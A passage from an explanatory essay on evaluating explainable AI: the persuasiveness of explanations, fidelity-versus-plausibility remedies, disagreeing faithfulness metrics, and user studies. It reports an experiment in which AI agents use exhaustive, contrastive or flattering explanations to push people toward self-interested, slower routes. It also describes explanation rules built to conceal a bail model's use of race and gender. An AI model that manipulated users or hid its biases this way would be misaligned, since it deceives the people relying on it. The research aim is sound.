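The second experiment had much lower stakes. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, imagined a shop owner who pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. They showed 50 people maps with several routes and their travel times, and asked them to choose a route. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and the participants chose again.

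Four of the agents gave explanations, each based on research into what people like or ignore in an explanation:

- **Exhaustive:** a long, entirely truthful discussion of matters such as topography and traffic lights, with no new information about the routes.
- **Contrastive:** a comparison of the recommended route with worse ones, leaving out those that were as good or better.
- **Statistical:** general formulas relating time, distance and speed.
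- **Sociable:** flattery, such as praise for the participant's "discerning taste".

The exhaustive and contrastive agents each changed people's choice more than 43% of the time, compared with 18% for the sociable agent and 15% for the statistical one. A fifth agent also recommended a route in its own interest, but it gave no explanation and listed the routes in a table in order of speed. It changed people's choice 10.7% of the time.

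Masters and colleagues emphasise that 88% of participants changed their minds after essentially meaningless explanations. That figure counts everyone who switched at least once, so it depends on how many opportunities they had to switch. Someone with only a 10% chance of switching each time would have an 88% chance of switching at least once in 20 opportunities. The rates for each agent are more informative, and they suggest that two of the four kinds of explanation were much more persuasive than the other two.

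Even the comparison with the fifth agent doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, since its table also helped participants see which route was fastest. The participants weren't really driving anywhere, so choosing a slower route had no consequences for them.

The results still complicate Gilpin's charge. The exhaustive agent didn't simplify anything or lie, and it was also the most popular. Asked which agent they would install in their own car, 40% of people chose it and 38% chose the contrastive one. A company could follow Gilpin's advice to provide more detail and use that detail to persuade.

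The participants could also have spotted the bad recommendations, because the map showed the travel times. Gilpin's condition concerns limitations that users *cannot* understand, but these participants often followed bad advice whose main fault was visible. A company that made sure its users could discover an explanation's limits might still profit because many of them wouldn't.

Masters and colleagues recommend that designers present only relevant information, help people make their own comparisons, and provide on request the full data behind a decision. They designed the fifth agent to follow such guidelines in everything except its choice of route. Because it still changed some people's minds, they suggest that AI systems should, where possible, present the information without making a recommendation.

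## How can explanations be tested if human approval can mislead?

Both remedies Herman proposed in 2017 still adapt explanations to their users, but they are meant to prevent this from lowering fidelity without anyone noticing. Herman did not want researchers to stop testing explanations on people. Other researchers have since proposed tests that leave out people's opinions altogether, though these tests also have problems.

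### Fit the tree first, cut it afterwards

Herman's first remedy splits the work into two steps. The designer first builds the most faithful explanation that the chosen form allows, without trying to simplify it, and scores it without human participants. The designer then adapts it to its users. In Herman's example, the first step produces a decision tree of depth 40, and the second removes everything below depth 10.

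Suppose a bank tests both trees against its loan-scoring network on 10,000 applications that it did not use to fit them. The deep tree agrees with the network on 9,700 applications and the cut tree on 9,100, so the bank can report that the cut lowered fidelity from 97% to 91%.

The bank can also report where the loss occurs. Wherever it cuts off a branch, the tree gives everyone who reaches that point the same answer. If 100 applicants reach one such point and the network approves 80 of them, the cut tree will answer "approve" for all 100 and be wrong about 20. At another point, it might be wrong about only one in 100. The bank could print these rates beside the answers, so that applicants would know how far to rely on theirs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends flagging the regions where surrogate models are unreliable.

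This test needs new applications, because a tree with 40 levels can memorise the ones it learned from and agree with the network on nearly all of them. Testing on those applications would exaggerate how much fidelity a shorter tree loses. On new applications, a shorter tree may lose very little fidelity, or even gain some.

The bank should also look for a better tree of depth 10. A program that searches many combinations of questions might find a tree that agrees with the network 93% of the time. Two of the six lost points would then be due to how the bank shortened the tree, not to the limit of ten questions.

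Herman thought the split would let researchers working on the first step do without "expensive and delicate" human evaluation, and let those working on the second compare users and applications without also testing the choice of vehicle. The split would also have exposed the four invented teams who lowered a method's fidelity from 0.9 to 0.5 while its ratings rose, because each team would have had to publish both numbers. But it does not limit how much fidelity the second step can give up, and users may still prefer the less faithful explanation.

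### A compromise between the model and the user

The second remedy is to include user conviction (*C*) in the formula that the explanation method optimises. Herman's term penalises only disagreement with the user. On its own, it would produce an explanation that simply repeated what the user expected, so it needs a second penalty for contradicting the model. Herman didn't write one down, but the squared difference is a natural choice. For a single output, the total is then

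$$(e - m)^2 + C(e - u)^2$$

where *m* is the model's output, *u* is what the user expects and *e* is what the explanation predicts. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to *e* is zero:

$$2(e - m) + 2C(e - u) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad e = \frac{m + Cu}{1 + C}$$

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of repaying a loan, and the applicant expects 0.3. With a conviction of 0, the explanation gives the model's figure of 0.9. With 0.5, it gives 0.7, and with a conviction of 1, it gives 0.6. Herman doesn't allow values above 1, so with this fidelity term the explanation never moves more than halfway towards the user's expectation.

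The designer can see exactly how large the distortion is and can reduce it by lowering *C*, but the applicant still receives a false number. If the lender approves anyone above 0.65, an applicant who reads 0.6 will think the model refused them. The formula also distorts the explanation most for the people who most need an accurate one, those who are confident in a mistaken belief.

The compromise might make more sense as a way of teaching people gradually. If the applicant accepts 0.7 as their new expectation, the next explanation (with *C* still at 0.5) will give 0.83, and the one after that 0.88. But people with high conviction are, by definition, reluctant to accept the first explanation.

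Herman listed three drawbacks of this remedy:

- **Incomplete coverage:** if the formula omits a trait that affects trust or understanding, that trait will go on biasing the results. The relevant traits may also differ between applications.
- **Knowledge representation:** it is expensive to find out what a person or group knows, and the result is always incomplete.
- **Several objectives at once:** a formula with many competing terms is harder to optimise, so the method may fail to find a reasonable explanation.

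The first drawback seems the most serious because it undermines the remedy's main benefit. A designer can see and adjust only the distortion that comes from terms in the formula. Conviction is also hard to measure. Herman treated it as a single number but suggested extending it to particular features or decisions, since someone may trust their judgment about income more than about debts.

### Four kinds of evaluation

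Both remedies require measuring fidelity without asking people for their opinion. Gilpin and colleagues sorted the evaluations they found in the literature into four kinds, three of which can do this. The faults in the last two columns follow from how each test works.

| Evaluation | Procedure | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness compared with the model | Run the surrogate and the model on the same inputs and count how often they agree | Wrong predictions | Right predictions for the wrong reasons |
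| Completeness on a substitute task | Compare the explanation with a slow but direct measurement, such as covering each part of a photograph in turn to see how the output changes | A saliency map that marks parts the model ignores | Effects that the direct measurement doesn't capture, such as two parts that matter only together |
| Detecting biased models | Train some models to have a known bias and check whether the explanations reveal it | An explanation that hides the planted bias | Failure to reveal other biases |
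| Human evaluation | Ask people whether the explanation is reasonable, or have them use it to predict the model's output or find its bias | Confusing explanations and, if people make predictions, misleading ones | A plausible falsehood, if people judge only reasonableness |

A planted bias is especially useful because the researcher knows one thing the explanation should reveal, even without understanding the rest of the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani, for example, wrote rules to hide a bail model's use of race and gender. The rules agreed with the model 98.2% of the time, so they would easily have passed the first test, but they would have failed the third because they mentioned neither race nor gender, which the researchers had built the model to use.

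Gilpin and colleagues matched these tests to types of explanation. They suggested the first two for accounts of how a network processes an input. For systems that generate their own explanations, they suggested human evaluation and tests for bias, and wrote that researchers could judge such systems by "how well they match user expectations". This advice is surprising because they had cited Herman's warning, and Herman feared that people would reward explanations for matching their expectations. They did add that judging only whether an explanation is reasonable can miss an unfaithful one. Checking the faithfulness of written explanations must therefore depend mainly on the test for planted biases.

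### Keeping opinions out of tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg gave stricter advice in 2020. They told researchers to state whether they were evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and to keep human judgments of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness. They argued that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. This is true of most people who rate explanations, though not quite true of a researcher who has planted a bias.

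They also advised against using "gold labels", the answers that people have marked as correct. Gold labels reflect what a model should do, but an explanation method has to account for the model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones. A planted bias doesn't have this problem because it is a fact about what the model actually does.

Another of their rules was not to infer faithfulness from how well people perform a task with the model's help. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The explanations would improve users' decisions without showing how the model reached its answers.

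Forward simulation, which exposed the misplaced heatmaps, is compatible with this rule because the researcher compares people's answers with the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as a way to get predictions from explanations that a computer can't run.

They also wanted researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Almost any method will fail on some input, so one counterexample is little evidence of whether it is useful. They preferred to ask which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough for. The error rates at each point of the bank's cut tree would help answer that question.

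### A formula in place of the participant

Forward simulation needs people, who cost money and vary a great deal. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) replaced them with a fixed calculation. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and check how well the total reproduces the model's output on unseen data. They fit only an overall level to the model, so the score can't come from a learning algorithm that fills in what the explanation left out.

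The lender's model, for example, approves applicants who have both a high income (A) and low debts (B), or who have repaid an earlier loan (C). A partial dependence plot, a common kind of explanation, shows the model's average output for each value of a feature. Across the eight equally common combinations of these features, a high income raises the approval rate from 50% to 75%, as do low debts, and a repaid loan raises it from 25% to 100%. To predict a decision from the plots, one starts at the overall approval rate of 62.5% and adds or subtracts half of each feature's effect. For a first-time borrower with a high income and low debts, this gives 0.625 + 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0.5, although the model approves this person (an output of 1). Across all eight cases, these predictions account for 73% of the variation in the model's decisions.

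Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, as they are here, no other way of adding up separate effects can do better. The missing 27% arises because A and B matter in combination. A person could easily understand the rule "(A and B) or C" and predict every case, but a sum of separate effects can't express it. Selbæk and Hammer accept this limitation. Their test measures how much information a particular formula can extract from an explanation, not what a person would understand. It also works only for explanations that can be written as a function of the features, which excludes most sentences.

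They then tested the metrics themselves by damaging explanations by known amounts and checking which scores got worse. Two common metrics, complexity and sparseness, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones, which makes sense because neither metric uses the model. More worryingly, *infidelity*, which measures how well an explanation predicts changes in the model's output, also failed this test on a shuffled explanation.

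### When faithfulness metrics disagree

Metrics meant to measure faithfulness often disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several of them ranked explanation methods for models that interpret documents. One metric had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but infidelity and monotonicity had no correlation with the rest. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two pass-or-fail metrics for written explanations gave different results in 48% of cases on one dataset, averaged over four language models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

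*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found similar problems with language models' written reasoning. Three classifiers judged the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where a hint had influenced the model. The classifiers' overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and by up to 43.4 points for particular types of hint. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. For DeepSeek-R1, one classifier gave a rate of 74.8% and another 94.8%, while earlier research reported 39%. The paper recommends that researchers describe their classifier in full and apply at least two to the same data.

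Some of this disagreement may come from bad metrics, but good ones can disagree too, as Shanklin and colleagues proved. For their proof, they invented a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing input 1 lowers the score by 12 points, and removing inputs 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations rank the inputs differently:

| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost with only these two (lower is better) | Score lost without these two (higher is better) |
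|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the most faithful by a different measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, so its infidelity is zero. But the model's score depends on combinations of inputs, and inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. So an explanation can be excellent at predicting the effects of single changes but poor at identifying a sufficient set of inputs.

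Shanklin and colleagues also give the example of a notice to a refused borrower. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the borrower's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's records overstated the borrower's credit use, the notice would give the borrower no reason to check.

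Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone wouldn't always work either. If a borrower has two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty, changing just one makes no difference, so the notice would leave out both.

Some researchers use language models as judges instead of metrics. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three of them rate explanations of why someone's request had been denied. It measured how often each judge rated a good explanation above a bad one; guessing would score 0.5. When the judges rated whether the stated reasons were true, they approved nearly everything and scored only 0.54 to 0.56 at detecting fidelity. When they rated whether changing the named facts would get the request granted, they scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.67 at identifying the explanations that would work.

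A question about a definite outcome seems much easier to answer than one about correctness. But they also test different things, because an explanation can give a true reason for a denial without telling the person everything they would have to change. So the high scores don't show that these judges can recognise an unfaithful explanation.

### Should metrics agree with people's ratings?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with human ratings of counterfactual explanations, such as "if the mushroom had no odour, the model would call it edible". The researchers chose 85 explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They had 167 people rate whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the predicted class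 was accurate.

They also calculated seven metrics, including *sparsity* (how many features change), *proximity* (how large the changes are) and *trust score* (how much closer the changed example is to its new class than to any other). Only trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. Combining metrics didn't help much, and most of the resulting models predicted people's ratings worse than guessing the average would.

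The patterns also differed between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. These conclusions are uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers calculated 126 correlations for the separate datasets, so about six would be significant by chance even if no metric were related to the ratings. Second, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no" on their rating scale, and they don't report reversing it. If they didn't, people's preferences were the opposite of those reported.

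The overall correlations are weak in either case, but they don't show that the metrics are bad. Sparsity correctly counts the changed features whether or not people like short explanations. The weak correlations are evidence against using sparsity to predict satisfaction, the practice that Liedeker and colleagues set out to question. They would be evidence against a measure of fidelity only if people's approval were a good guide to fidelity, an assumption that Herman and the others challenged.

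The experiment also had little chance of finding a link between approval and basic fidelity. The researchers used only explanations that had passed a check that the described change altered the model's output, so people's ratings could differ only for other reasons. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations within a dataset, and individual raters agreed little with one another.

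A fairer test of a fidelity metric would compare its scores with how well people predict the model's output, much as Baer and colleagues did with their misplaced heatmaps.

### Better experiments with people

Researchers who test faithfulness without human participants still need experiments with people, because a decision tree of depth 40 may be almost perfectly faithful and still teach an applicant nothing. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, argue that explainable AI is ultimately meant to meet the needs of society, so researchers can't establish its value without studying users.

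Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers that included user studies, which Suh and colleagues found to be a small minority of the field. Most of these studies were hard to reproduce and didn't discuss their limitations. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, and their participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real users and applications. Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards, more recognition for good user studies and less reliance on evaluation without people.

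That last request is compatible with the advice from Jacovi and Goldberg, though the two seem to conflict. A researcher can measure whether an explanation matches the model without asking anyone, then test whether it gives people accurate beliefs about the model. Much of the trouble comes from using one result to answer both questions. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for leaving the objectives of their evaluations underspecified.

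An experiment with the lender's rules could combine these suggestions and test Herman's claim directly. The researchers would first ask participants which of the eight kinds of applicant they expect the model to approve. They would then show some participants the rule "approve if C" and others the less faithful "approve if A". A third group would get a placebo, such as "the model considers every application carefully", and a fourth would get nothing. Everyone would then predict the model's eight decisions, and those given a text would also rate it.

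If Herman is right, participants who expected income to decide everything will rate "approve if A" higher than "approve if C", even though anyone who applies the first rule will get five decisions right instead of seven.
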